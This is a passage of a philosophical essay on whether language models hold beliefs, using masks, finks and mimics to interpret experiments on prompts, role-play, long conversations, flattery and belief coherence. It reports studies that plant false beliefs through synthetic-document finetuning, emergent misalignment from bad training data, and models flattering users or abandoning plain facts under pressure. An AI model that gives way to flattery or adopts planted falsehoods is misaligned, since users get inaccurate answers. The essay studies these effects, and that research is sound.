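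The researchers used synthetic document finetuning, further training on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. They wrote about 20,000 documents, averaging 1,000 tokens each, on the theme that Qwen3 believes some falsehood. One set said that Qwen3 wrongly thinks the enzyme carbonic anhydrase uses magnesium, when it uses zinc. The documents never showed Qwen3 making the mistake. The researchers then asked eight questions about what Qwen3 believes and eight about the enzyme, four times each, under different system prompts. The prompt told the model that it was Qwen3, that it was Claude, that it should role-play Qwen3, or nothing. A fifth prompt was a long one of the kind that companies use. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how strongly it expressed the belief in question.

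Under every prompt, the model said that Qwen3 had the false belief. It tended to assert the falsehood itself more often when the prompt called it Qwen3, and most often when the prompt asked for role-play. In an example the researchers picked for its contrast, the model said as Qwen3 that another enzyme doesn't need lipoic acid (scored 10) and as Claude that it does (scored 1). The effect was much weaker for falsehoods that could hurt the user, such as one about when a poisonous nickel compound forms. It also varied between harmless falsehoods. The model hardly adopted a claim about haemoglobin, and it repeated the myth that the Great Wall is visible from space as readily when it was Claude as when it was Qwen3. When the researchers put up to 30,000 tokens of the documents in the conversation instead of training the model on them, it said that Qwen3 was mistaken but did not adopt the mistake.

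In a separate test, they trained the model on events of 2025 and on the fact that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. A network strictly imitating Qwen3 should then decline to discuss those events. The model declined 17 per cent of the time when role-playing Qwen3, 5 or 6 per cent under the other two Qwen prompts, 2 per cent as Claude, and never without a system prompt. The differences are in the predicted direction but small, and the researchers had expected larger ones. They regard the whole study as a negative result and think Qwen3-32B is mostly well described as simply being Qwen3.

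The results suggest that the name in a prompt can decide which of two incompatible claims the same weights produce. If the model is the bearer, its dispositions about such an enzyme are mixed and depend on the name. Making the Qwen3 character the bearer doesn't yield a simple believer of the falsehood either, because under the Qwen3 prompt the model also answered that Qwen models wrongly leave out lipoic acid, whose role it called well established. A person can admit that some of her beliefs are probably false, but she can't easily believe a particular claim while also believing that she is wrong about it. Each answer is consistent within its own conversation, but the second is what one would expect from a network that has learned facts about a character called Qwen3 and doesn't always speak as that character.

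The researchers think it very plausible that the model was just following instructions. Companies train models to adopt the identity that a system prompt gives them, so "You are Qwen3" may work as a request to play that role. The researchers propose training the model to identify as a given persona and then questioning it with no system prompt. If it still asserted the falsehood, it would be harder to attribute the effect to a request in the prompt.

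## Whether a prompt hides a belief, changes it or shows there was none

Qwen3-32B asserted some falsehoods more readily when its prompt called it Qwen3, and the researchers suspected that it was only playing a part. If so, it may still have believed the truth while the prompt kept it from saying so. The prompt may instead have changed its belief for the length of the conversation, or the model may never have had a settled belief on the subject. Philosophers have drawn similar distinctions about the dispositions of glasses, poisons and electrical wires.

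### Masks and finks

Johnston (1992) called the packing around a fragile glass a *mask*, because it blocks the usual effect of a blow but leaves the glass fragile. Bird (1998) used the same example but preferred the word *antidote*, which fits poisons because a poison is still a poison when an antidote keeps it from harming anyone.

A *fink*, which C. B. Martin described in 1994, changes the disposition itself. Suppose a wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, that detects when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live just in time. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, but until then it is dead. The device can also run in reverse, so that a live wire goes dead whenever a conductor touches it. The simple conditional analysis gives the wrong result in both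 cases because it equates what the wire is disposed to do with what it would do if touched.

In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird describe a very hot fire in a fireplace, which is disposed to burn the house down. If a heat detector sets off sprinklers that put the fire out, the detector is a fink, because it removes the fire's disposition. If the detector instead drops steel plates around the fireplace, the fire keeps its disposition and the plates mask it.

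Interference can also make something seem to have a disposition it lacks. In an example from Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Philosophers call this kind of interference a *mimic*. A prompt can also be a mimic, since a model that knows nothing about cobalt can still give its atomic number as 27 if the user has just mentioned that number.

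In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis repaired the conditional analysis to deal with finks. In slightly simplified form, he proposed that an object is disposed to respond in a certain way to a trigger if and only if it has an intrinsic property B such that, if the trigger occurred and the object kept B for long enough, the trigger and B would together cause the response. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has whatever its surroundings, such as the arrangement of its molecules. A live wire attached to the reversed device meets this condition because it has free electrons, and if it kept them when a conductor touched it, it would conduct.

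The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the repair doesn't seem to help with masks, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure throughout the blow and still doesn't break. Lewis's answer was to describe dispositions more exactly. For example, a poison is a substance that kills if someone swallows it *without its antidote*.

The difference between masks and finks matters for language models because a prompt doesn't change the weights. If the trained model is what has the dispositions, a prompt can mask them but can't remove them. If a single conversation has them, a prompt can add or remove them, because the text is part of the conversation. This is only loosely like a fink, since a long conversation usually has its effect before anyone asks the relevant question. A fink in the strict sense would be a question whose own wording changed how the model was disposed to answer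 in that conversation.

### Four things a prompt can do

Suppose that a model says a town's library closes at eight, but says six when the user puts some other text before the question. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The text is a mask. The user asked the model to play a clerk who gets the hours wrong, and the model still has the other dispositions that go with believing that the library closes at eight.
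- The text works like a fink. The user insisted on six for an hour, and the model now treats six as the closing time in everything it writes or does in that conversation.
- The text is evidence. The user pasted in a notice of new opening hours, and anyone who believed the old ones would have changed her mind.
- The first answer was prompt-bound. The model said eight only because the earlier questions happened to mention evening visits, so it had no general disposition for the text to hide or remove.

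Only the last explanation implies that the model never believed the library closed at eight. If the text was evidence, the change even suggests that the model did believe this, since believers revise their beliefs in response to evidence.

Deleting the text does not show whether it was a mask, a fink or a genuine notice. In all three cases, a model without memory will go back to saying eight in a fresh conversation. Deletion mainly reveals prompt-bound answers. If an experimenter asks in ten neutral ways and gets eight, six and nine, the model had no settled answer for the text to hide. To tell the other explanations apart, she should leave the text in place and cancel it, for example by saying that the game is over or that the notice came from another library.

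| Explanation | Neutral questions, text deleted | User cancels the text | Inference and action | Does the text give a reason to say six? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Steadily eight | Eight returns | Still based on eight, at least outside the role | No |
| Fink | Steadily eight | Six persists | Based on six | No |
| Evidence | Steadily eight | Eight returns if the user discredits the notice | Based on six | Yes |
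| Prompt-bound | Varies with the wording | No steady answer to return to | Varies with the wording | Not necessarily |

Dutta and colleagues pressed small models to accept false answers, then withdrew those answers. Llama often kept to the false answer, as one would expect if the conversation had worked like a fink and removed the model's disposition to answer correctly. The DeepSeek model went back to the right answer, so the pressure seems only to have masked that disposition.

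The experimenter can test whether a text works as evidence by replacing it with one of the same length and tone that gives no reason to say six. If the model changes its answer just as often, the reasons in the original text probably didn't cause the change.

The test of inference and action can be fooled by a thorough performance, because the performer also acts on what would follow from the belief. An actor playing the mistaken clerk will tell visitors to hurry at half past five. Schwitzgebel counts preparing for a method-acting role among the unusual circumstances in which someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous might not act as if they do. An experimenter can look for what lies behind the role by challenging what the character says or by looking inside the model.

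### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, did both. Their main model was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and they repeated the key tests on a much smaller Qwen model. The models played ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of some period. For each of the fifteen characters, the researchers had Claude write 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the "luminiferous aether" carries light, and 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Since all the statements are false, any difference in how the model treats the two sets should come from the role.

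The researchers put the models into character in four ways. They described the character in a system prompt, supplied up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, or fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. In the fourth and more thorough method, Open Character Training, the model learned from a written account of the character's voice and outlook, and then from descriptions of itself that it had written in character. The simpler methods were enough to produce a convincing performance. With the system prompt, Llama answered every question about details such as its name and birthplace as the character would, and after fine-tuning on the 300 answers it did so 98.4 per cent of the time.

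The researchers then put one of the character's false beliefs into the model's own previous reply and asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The Llama fine-tuned on 300 answers stood by the claim only 14.2 per cent of the time. Pressure alone doesn't explain this, because the model stood by the character's true beliefs 64.9 per cent of the time. It often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character. When a new question depended on the claim, the model reasoned from it 34.5 per cent of the time. The model also had the character's system prompt during these tests. It stood by the claims more often when the method was more thorough, so a system prompt alone produced even less commitment.

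They also used a probe, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning on 300 answers raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The roles did have some effect, because the probe scored falsehoods that the character would accept differently from those he would reject. The scores should be read with some caution, though. The character's false beliefs scored 0.43 after training, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average falsehood. Outdated science sounds plausible, and the probe may respond to plausibility as well as truth.

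For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, the effect seen in the model that turned malicious after training on insecure code. Their Llama model, trained on bad medical advice instead, gave malicious answers to open-ended questions only 6 per cent of the time. But when the researchers put false statements into its replies and challenged them, it stood by the statements 56 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 82 per cent of the time. The probe's score for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible rose by 0.28.

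The role-play seems to hide the model's beliefs, because the model spoke as the character but usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged, and its internal activity hardly changed. Emergent misalignment seems to change the model's dispositions, since its assertions, its inferences and the probe's scores all changed, and there was no role for the user to cancel. But the change was selective, and the probe's scores for neutral statements hardly moved. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers tested the malicious models and the historical characters on different claims.

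Open Character Training had an intermediate effect. Llama stood by the character's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, more often than the malicious model stood by its falsehoods, but Llama's probe scores rose by only about 0.12. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. So a role that starts as pretence can become a real change if a developer trains the model in it thoroughly enough.

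### Long conversations

A user can also change a model's answers without asking it to play a character. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views, gave them a task, and then asked again. Some models debated or tried to persuade each other, while others read long texts or did research online. The researchers also offered the models tools whose use implied a view, such as the disposable and reusable utensils that Friedman and Duede describe.

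After debates about moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7 per cent of cases and its choice of action in 40.6 per cent. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its stated view in 24.9 per cent and its choice of action in 40.0 per cent. Reading had smaller effects. For example, Grok 4 changed its stated view on 27.2 per cent of political questions and its action on 23.3 per cent.

This is a good candidate for something like a fink, because the changes went beyond what the models asserted. But the overall percentages don't show that a model changed its action on the same questions where it changed its stated view. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of the conversation, stated views shifted early, while choices of action kept shifting in longer ones. If the models had simply replaced one belief with another, we would expect views and actions to change together.

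It is also unclear whether the models were responding to evidence. Persuaders who gave GPT-5 relevant information changed its stated view in 72.7 per cent of cases, but those who appealed to empathy did so in 65.7 per cent and those who cited high-status supporters in 64.4 per cent. This comparison doesn't settle much, because someone else's perspective may be a good reason to change one's mind on a moral question.

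Geng and colleagues tested the reading material more directly by blanking out the sentences closest in meaning to each political question. Grok 4 still changed its view on 83 to 90 per cent of the questions in this smaller test after reading conservative texts, whether they removed 10 sentences or 200. When they gave it only the relevant sentences, it did so on 77 to 90 per cent. The relevant sentences were therefore sufficient but not necessary, and Geng and colleagues attribute the shifts to the general framing of the texts. But a long political book can also give reasons for a policy in passages that never mention it.

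The researchers asked for the models' views immediately afterwards and didn't study how long the changes lasted. A model that has just spent ten rounds defending a position may still be arguing for it, in which case the debate only masked its earlier view. A change also shows that a view was lost only if the model had a steady view to begin with, so it would help to know how often its answers vary when nothing has happened in between. It is therefore still unclear which of these shifts are masks, finks or prompt-bound answers.

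### Flattery and leading questions

Suppose a user confidently but wrongly says that cobalt has atomic number 28, and the model agrees. The user's confidence is some evidence, but it shouldn't outweigh everything the model learned about chemistry in training. If the model agrees as readily with a schoolchild as with a chemist, it probably isn't responding to evidence.

The experimenter can then ask, in the same conversation, how many neutrons an atom of cobalt-57 contains. This question is better than asking about cobalt-59, because the model is less likely to have memorised the answer. If the answer is 30, the model is still using 27 and its agreement was superficial. If the answer is 29, the model is now using 28 in its inference too, and she should check whether it returns to 27 when she admits that she was testing it. The model's earlier "yes" may influence these answers, because it is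 part of the conversation. She can avoid this by putting the user's claim and the neutron question in one message and telling the model to answer only the question.

A leading question, such as "Cobalt is number 28, isn't it?", should be paired with one that suggests a different answer. If the model also says yes to "Cobalt is number 27, isn't it?", neither yes is good evidence of a belief, since the question supplied the answer each time. Neutral questions are needed to show whether the model has a settled answer. If it steadily answers 27 to those, the first leading question interfered with an existing disposition. If its answers to neutral questions vary as well, its earlier yes to 27 was prompt-bound, and the question that prompted it was a mimic.

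### When training causes the interference

A model's readiness to agree with its users usually comes from training and is in the same weights as its knowledge of chemistry. It is therefore internal to the model, unlike packing that keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Philosophers disagree about whether an object's intrinsic properties can mask its dispositions (stop them from showing) or fink them (remove them when they would be triggered).

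Handfield and Bird think an object's own intrinsic properties can't hide one of its dispositions, at least when the interference is lasting. In Lewis's story, a sorcerer protects a fragile glass by standing ready to cast a spell if anything strikes it. Suppose he instead enchants the glass in advance, giving it an intrinsic property that would change its structure on impact. Handfield and Bird think this glass isn't fragile. In their example of masking, Joon is lactose intolerant and avoids discomfort by mixing the enzyme lactase into his milk, while Jim's body makes its own lactase. The added enzyme masks Joon's intolerance, but it would be odd to say that Jim is also intolerant and that his body masks it. On this view, a model that always gives in to confident users has no hidden disposition to insist on 27 when they disagree.

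Ashwell (2010) argues in *Superficial Dispositionalism* that if we accept masks and finks, we should accept intrinsic ones too. One example in this debate is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. The skin is part of the berry and makes it safe to swallow whole, but peeling the berry doesn't make it poisonous, because it was poisonous already.

In *On the Reality of Intrinsically Finkable Dispositions*, Tugby (2016) imagines a robot, Batfink, that carries enough electric charge to kill anyone who touches it, but has a component that disconnects its battery at the moment of contact. He argues that the robot was disposed to electrocute people all along, because the mere absence of the component couldn't give it a new power to kill. On his general test, an object has a disposition despite an intrinsic fink, such as this component, if it has a part that we would ordinarily think confers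 the disposition, and if one could remove the fink without making any positive change to the rest of the object. Aluminium fails this test. It resembles metals that rust, but it forms a protective film when exposed to oxygen, and nobody can prevent this without turning it into a different material.

Some trained habits would pass the test. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned their characters with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small, separate set of adjustments. Removing the adjustments restores the original model, so it is reasonable to say that its dispositions were there underneath. Training that alters all the weights leaves no separate adjustments to remove, and a model trained that way is more like aluminium. Handfield and Bird would still ask which object we mean. A pile of uranium may be disposed to melt down, but the uranium together with a fail-safe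 mechanism that prevents this is not. Likewise, the original model might be disposed to say 27 while the model with its adjustments isn't.

The dispute matters less for belief than for fragility, because belief involves many dispositions. The enchanted glass has lost the one response at issue, but a model that gives in to confident users may still answer 27 to neutral questions, calculate with 27, and type 27 into a program. Even if Handfield and Bird are right that the model has no disposition to insist on 27 under pressure, it lacks only that disposition and matches the rest of the stereotype.

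They raise another problem that is harder to avoid. Someone who is bad at concentrating may add 189 and 277 and get 456 instead of 466. If we allow intrinsic masks, we can say that he is disposed to give the right answer but that his poor concentration masks this disposition. But he is also disposed to give the wrong answer, so we need a reason to treat one disposition as showing which rule he follows and the other as interference. Handfield and Bird call this the *privileging problem*. For a model that says 27 to neutral questioners and 28 to confident ones, we can't choose 27 just because it is correct, since beliefs can be false. A dispositionalist can choose 27 if the model uses it in a wider range of situations and its inferences and actions also depend on it. Otherwise, there may be no reason to privilege either number.

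### Whether masks can excuse everything

Someone determined to say that a model believes the answer is 27 could claim that something masked the belief whenever the model answers wrongly. The owner of a glass could likewise insist that it is fragile and blame an unnamed interference whenever it survives a blow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that "if struck it would break, other things being equal" amounts to "if struck it would break, unless it didn't", which is true of everything. Appealing to ideal conditions doesn't help, because even a sheet of paper would break under ideal conditions for breaking, and a model will assert almost anything given a suitable prompt.

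In *On dispositional masks*, Turyn says that an account of masks must, among other things, distinguish a masked disposition from one that the object lacks, and a mask from mere chance. When a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails. Similarly, if sampling produces 28 once in seventeen tries, we don't need a mask to explain that answer. Turyn also argues that a mask may make a response less likely without preventing it. Bubble wrap that cuts a glass's chance of breaking from 100 per cent to 10 is a mask even if the glass breaks.

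An experimenter can therefore test a claim about masks by comparing how often the model gives an answer with and without the suspected mask. If a model says 27 in 95 of 100 neutral conversations but in only 40 of 100 after flattery, the flattery is interfering with a steady disposition to say 27. If it says 27 in 40 of 100 either way, there was no steady disposition for the flattery to mask.

Lewis's more exact descriptions may not remove the need for masks. Instead of saying that flattery masks the model's belief, we could say that the model is disposed to answer 27 *when nobody flatters it*, but then each new failure can become another exception. Turyn objects that there are infinitely many possible exceptions to list, and that if the laws of nature involve chance, even a perfectly specific disposition may fail to show itself. If we extend the list after every failure, we also can't use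 it to predict how the model will respond to the next prompt.

Anyone who claims that a prompt only hides a belief should say beforehand what would prove her wrong. She might predict that the model will answer 27 again when the user cancels the prompt, and that it will use 27 in tasks the prompt doesn't affect. She might also predict that flattery will shift the model's answers about nickel and copper to a similar extent, because a general habit of agreeing probably wouldn't affect only cobalt. If these predictions fail, she should withdraw the claim that the model believes the answer is 27, or say only that it is in between believing and not believing it.

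A company may run its customer-service model under one system prompt all the time. The prompt then resembles the berry's skin, because it is present in all normal conditions. Suppose the model says 27 only without that prompt. A researcher who tests it without the prompt may conclude that it believes the answer is 27, but customers will never get that answer. On Manley and Wasserman's analysis, a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. The analysis doesn't settle whether the model believes the answer is 27, because the researcher and the customers count different cases as relevant.

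## How much coherence belief requires

Even people who agree about which prompts matter can disagree about how consistent a model must be across them to count as believing something. They might require perfect consistency, only as much as people have, enough for the purpose at hand, or enough for us to predict what the model will do from what we say it believes.

### Four standards

A perfectly consistent believer has no conflicting beliefs, accepts everything that follows from what she believes, and has credences that obey the rules of probability. Those rules require her credences in a proposition and its negation to add up to 1. Suppose someone's credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.6 and her credence that it won't is 0.5. She should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.10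 and together pay one dollar, so she loses ten cents whether or not it rains.

Nobody's beliefs are fully coherent. David Lewis had conflicting beliefs about the street and the railway in Princeton, but he still had beliefs about Princeton. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), an early attempt to detect and edit beliefs in models, points out that strict definitions rule out many beliefs people hold. It requires "some kind of logical consistency" and sensitivity to new information.

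It is more realistic to expect human-level consistency. Models sometimes answer differently when a user rewords a problem, act against their stated confidence, or give estimates that break the rules of probability. The economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that people do these things too, but models may do them more often. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), model beliefs depend far more on context than human or animal beliefs do, partly because models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

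When comparing a person's coherence with a model's, it matters which topics they are inconsistent about, as well as how often. A person may give two different accounts of last Tuesday's lunch but never waver about whether the earth is round. A model could contradict itself just as often overall but be consistent about trivia and waver about the shape of the earth.

Schwitzgebel's standard is that the pattern of dispositions be good enough for the purpose at hand. A language model meets it much more easily when a pupil looks up one atomic number than when a chemist relies on the model through a long argument. Because the standard is vague, it can't settle a dispute between people who have the same purpose but tolerate different amounts of incoherence.

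The last standard is predictive usefulness. In a blog post, Wilder describes two extremes. One is a completely disordered agent, whose response to one situation gives us no information about its response to another, so we can't usefully ascribe beliefs to it. The other is an agent that always acts to get the best expected result given its credences, so a few facts about what it believes and wants predict everything it does. Wilder thinks it is productive to ascribe beliefs to a system that is coherent enough for us to infer what it will do next from its beliefs and goals.

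Predictability isn't enough for belief. An invented model that gives cobalt's atomic number as 28 on Tuesdays and 27 on other days is perfectly predictable. We could explain its answers by saying it believes that cobalt gains a proton every Tuesday, but Wilder notes that any behaviour makes sense if we ascribe sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. He concludes that we need some account of what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances. So perfect consistency, though too strict as a requirement, remains useful as an ideal that a believer approximates.

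### Two models with the same average

In an invented example, a researcher asks each of two models 100 times whether cobalt has atomic number 27. In 70 trials she asks neutrally, and in the other 30 she adds that she is sure the number is 28. Both models say yes 70 times. One, the erratic model, answers at random, with a 70 per cent chance of saying yes in either setting. The other, the pliable model, always says yes to the neutral question and never says yes when challenged.

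| | Yes in 70 neutral trials | Yes in 30 challenged trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic model | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Pliable model | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The average doesn't show how each answer depends on its trigger, which is what a dispositionalist most wants to know. If the researcher asks neutrally twice, the pliable model always gives the same answer, while the erratic model does so only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 plus 0.3 × 0.3), little more than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

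For the pliable model, the figure of 70 also depends on the researcher's choice of trials. If she had challenged it 90 times and asked neutrally 10 times, it would have said yes only 10 times, while the erratic model would still have said yes about 70 times. Someone who knows only the average will predict "yes" every time and be right in about 70 per cent of the original trials for either model. Someone who also knows whether each question was neutral or a challenge will always be right about the pliable model but no better at predicting the erratic one.

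The trials don't show that the erratic model has a credence of 0.7. A model that had that credence and always gave the likelier answer would say yes all 100 times. To find out whether the erratic model has a credence, the researcher would have to ask it how likely the claim is and what bets it would take. The two models are easy to tell apart, because the erratic one would say no to three challenges in a row less than 3 per cent of the time.

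The four standards give these verdicts on whether each model believes that the number is 27:

| Standard | Erratic model | Pliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect consistency | No | No, since it denies the claim when someone merely contradicts it |
| Human-level consistency | No, since people rarely answer a plain question at random unless they are guessing | Possibly, since people also give way to a confident speaker while keeping their own opinion |
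| Good enough for the purpose | No, for nearly any purpose | Yes for looking up the number, no for settling an argument about it |
| Predictive usefulness | No, since ascribing the belief predicts no better than the average does | Yes, if its calculations and actions also fit the belief |

Whether the pliable model counts as believing under the last standard depends on which number it uses to calculate neutrons after a challenge, and the 100 trials don't measure that.

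### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder applied the standard of predictive usefulness to nine language models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They chose questions whose answers a model couldn't know for certain, with 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient in a US health survey had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and whether one condition in a survey experiment had produced a higher average response than another.

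The model was given 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely a "yes" was, one as a number, one on a five-point scale and one as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision. For the patients, one prompt just asked whether to screen for the disease. Four told the model to screen if the probability was at least a stated threshold. Four said how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to screen a healthy one, and four offered a bet on whether the patient was sick.

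The twelve prompts with stated conditions form matching sets of three. Suppose a bet wins *r* points if the patient is sick and loses one point otherwise. If the probability of disease is *p*, the average gain is *pr* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). When *r* is 4, the bet is worth taking if *p* is above 20 per cent. To maximise its average points, a model should accept this bet whenever it would screen at a 20 per cent threshold, or screen when missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test.

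Smolin and Wilder then assumed that the model has one hidden number for each case, *z*, between 0 and 1. They interpreted *z* as its degree of belief that the answer is yes. The model's reported probability should vary around *z*, and its decisions should follow this formula:

log-odds of deciding "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of *z*)

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same from case to case. β is always positive, so a higher *z* makes "yes" more likely. Once we know *z*, one response to a case should not help us predict another.

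The researchers estimated the formulas on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they calculated *z* from the three likelihood reports and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then calculated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. Both predictions should be accurate for a coherent model and inaccurate for a disordered one.

One measure of success was how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their responses. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower. The weaker models' chance of deciding "yes" rose only weakly and noisily with *z*, while the most capable models came closer to switching from "no" to "yes" at a definite point. Allowing two hidden numbers for each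 case, or more flexible curves, barely improved the predictions.

In a harder test, the researchers predicted responses to kinds of prompt, and in whole domains, that they had not used to estimate the formulas. Predictions remained accurate for the strongest models but became much worse for weaker ones. A formula fitted to every prompt separately could capture sixteen unrelated habits that all happen to depend on, say, the patient's age. Such habits would less easily explain how a formula learned from screening decisions and Werewolf can predict bets on survey experiments.

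Weaker models also responded differently to equivalent prompts. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the matching decision, and this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models did have degrees of belief but converted them into actions differently for each kind of prompt. A person who dislikes gambling might do the same, so a difference between framings is weaker evidence against belief than it first seems.

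For the strongest models, the answer to a single prompt asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success of using all the other responses. For weak models, that answer was a much worse summary.

### Reasoning as a source of different beliefs

Smolin and Wilder ran their test of branched reasoning on two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to see whether a belief belongs to the model or to one run of it. Each model wrote five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, and the researchers asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 probabilities for each model in each domain.

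Answers to a single case were more alike when they followed the same piece of reasoning, and shared reasoning explained about half the variation among them. When the researchers predicted a run's decisions from its probability reports, or the reverse, they usually did better with evidence from the same reasoning, sometimes much better. Evidence from other reasoning about the same case still helped, as one would expect if runs of a model share most of what it learned in training but reach different conclusions.

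These results qualify the idea of a single hidden number. The main experiment estimated one *z* for each case from responses in separate runs. If a model's conclusion depends on how its reasoning happened to go, that *z* is an average over runs with somewhat different degrees of belief. The gap may be smaller in the strongest models, but Smolin and Wilder did not run this test on them.

### What the hidden number leaves out

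"Belief" in this experiment means a degree of belief that helps an observer predict related answers and decisions. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. For example, if software turned the score from a hospital's risk calculator into answers to the 16 prompts, one number would predict every answer, but few people would say that the calculator believes the patient is ill. A dispositionalist can reply that the calculator has almost none of the other dispositions that go with the belief, such as a tendency to explain it, defend it or act on it in an unfamiliar situation.

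The experiment also doesn't test those dispositions in language models, because no prompt disputes the model's answer or offers it new evidence. If the pliable model treated patients as it treats cobalt, it would look perfectly coherent, since its weakness shows only when it is challenged. The method also doesn't suit common knowledge, because it relies on differences between more and less likely cases, and a fact like cobalt's atomic number has only one case.

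A model can also choose coherently without explaining its choices accurately. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had eight versions of four model families choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs, that each had a low, medium or high rating on four attributes. They used a model's past choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute, and these weights correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of its choices in new cases. The attribute that the model named as most important had the largest estimated weight only 61 per cent of the time.

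That second figure probably understates how well the models reported their reasons. Freedman and Toni looked for the attribute that best supported the predicted choice, so when the prediction was wrong, a sensible reason for the actual choice would usually count as a mismatch. If all the matches came from correctly predicted choices, the match rate among those choices would be about 76 per cent. Freedman and Toni call the result "superficial belief", adapting Schwitzgebel's superficialism. The weights describe what a model prioritises, so they seem closer to preferences than to beliefs.

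### Changing what counts as true

Smolin and Wilder varied the task but kept the facts of each case the same. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) varied what counts as true in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with at most about 14 billion weights. The models judged statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean.

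The researchers added statements that are neither true nor false. Some were about invented things that the models could not have seen in training, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Others came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that SpongeBob's home, Bikini Bottom, is in the Pacific Ocean. They then changed the definition of truth to include one of these groups and checked whether ordinary true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", still counted as true. They called each true statement that lost this status a retraction.

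They made the change in two ways. To study internal activity, they trained a probe to separate true statements from the rest, then trained it again with the invented statements labelled as true. To study behaviour, they put 100 of the invented statements before a multiple-choice question asking whether a real statement was true, false or neither.

| Statements treated as true | Subject | Retractions in internal readings | Retractions in behaviour |
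|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Cities | 2.1% | 36.3% |
| Invented | Medicines | 4.5% | 27.1% |
| Invented | Words | 32.7% | 21.4% |
| Fictional | Cities | 0.4% | 26.1% |
| Fictional | Medicines | 0.6% | 24.6% |
| Fictional | Words | 4.1% | 18.4% |

Invented statements caused more retractions than fictional ones in every subject, both inside the models and in their answers. Dies and colleagues conclude that a model's judgements of truth are least stable when it deals with unfamiliar material. Cities were the most stable subject internally but the least stable in the models' answers. They think the order of subjects in the answers partly reflects how many statements each model accepted to begin with, since it could only retract those.

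The behavioural percentages are shares of all the true statements, including those the models rejected at the start. The models initially accepted only about 61 per cent of the true statements about cities. Of those, they gave up about 59 per cent after reading the invented statements and 43 per cent after reading the fictional ones. That is a lot of instability for plain facts about geography, but the models were also poor at the task to begin with. The researchers didn't test the effect of 100 ordinary sentences, so some of the change may have come from the longer prompt.

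In the internal readings, the model was the same for both probes and only the probe's training labels changed, so a retraction there means that the probe drew its line between true and untrue in a different place. This is good evidence that the models represent unfamiliar nonsense about words much as they represent real definitions, but not that any model stopped believing a definition. The behavioural test comes closer to showing a lost belief, because the models gave different answers, and sentences about Norminsk are no reason to doubt that Surat is in India.

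### Giving up the plainest facts

Even if ordinary beliefs can be this unsteady, a model might still have a few that are more secure. Sokol and colleagues looked for these *core beliefs* by pressing models to deny five well-established facts. A belief is core if so many others depend on it that giving it up would mean revising a great deal else. Someone can be certain what she had for breakfast, but that belief isn't core because hardly anything depends on it, whereas all counting and measuring depends on two and two making four. The idea resembles the philosopher W. V. Quine's web of belief, in which some beliefs are near the edge and others close to the centre.

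We can expect someone who can't answer an argument against a core belief to keep the belief and suspect the argument. Sokol and colleagues tested whether a model would do the same by giving it 20 challenges in one conversation. These included appeals to friendship, sceptical arguments, attempts to use the model's concessions against it, and attacks on how it argued.

The October 2025 group comprised GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, two Gemini 2.5 models and two DeepSeek models. They typically gave up a fact within three to eight turns. The February 2026 group included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini 3 models. Some of these resisted appeals to friendship but gave in to sceptical arguments. They first conceded that their confidence came only from patterns in text, then extended this to facts about the world, and finally withdrew the fact.

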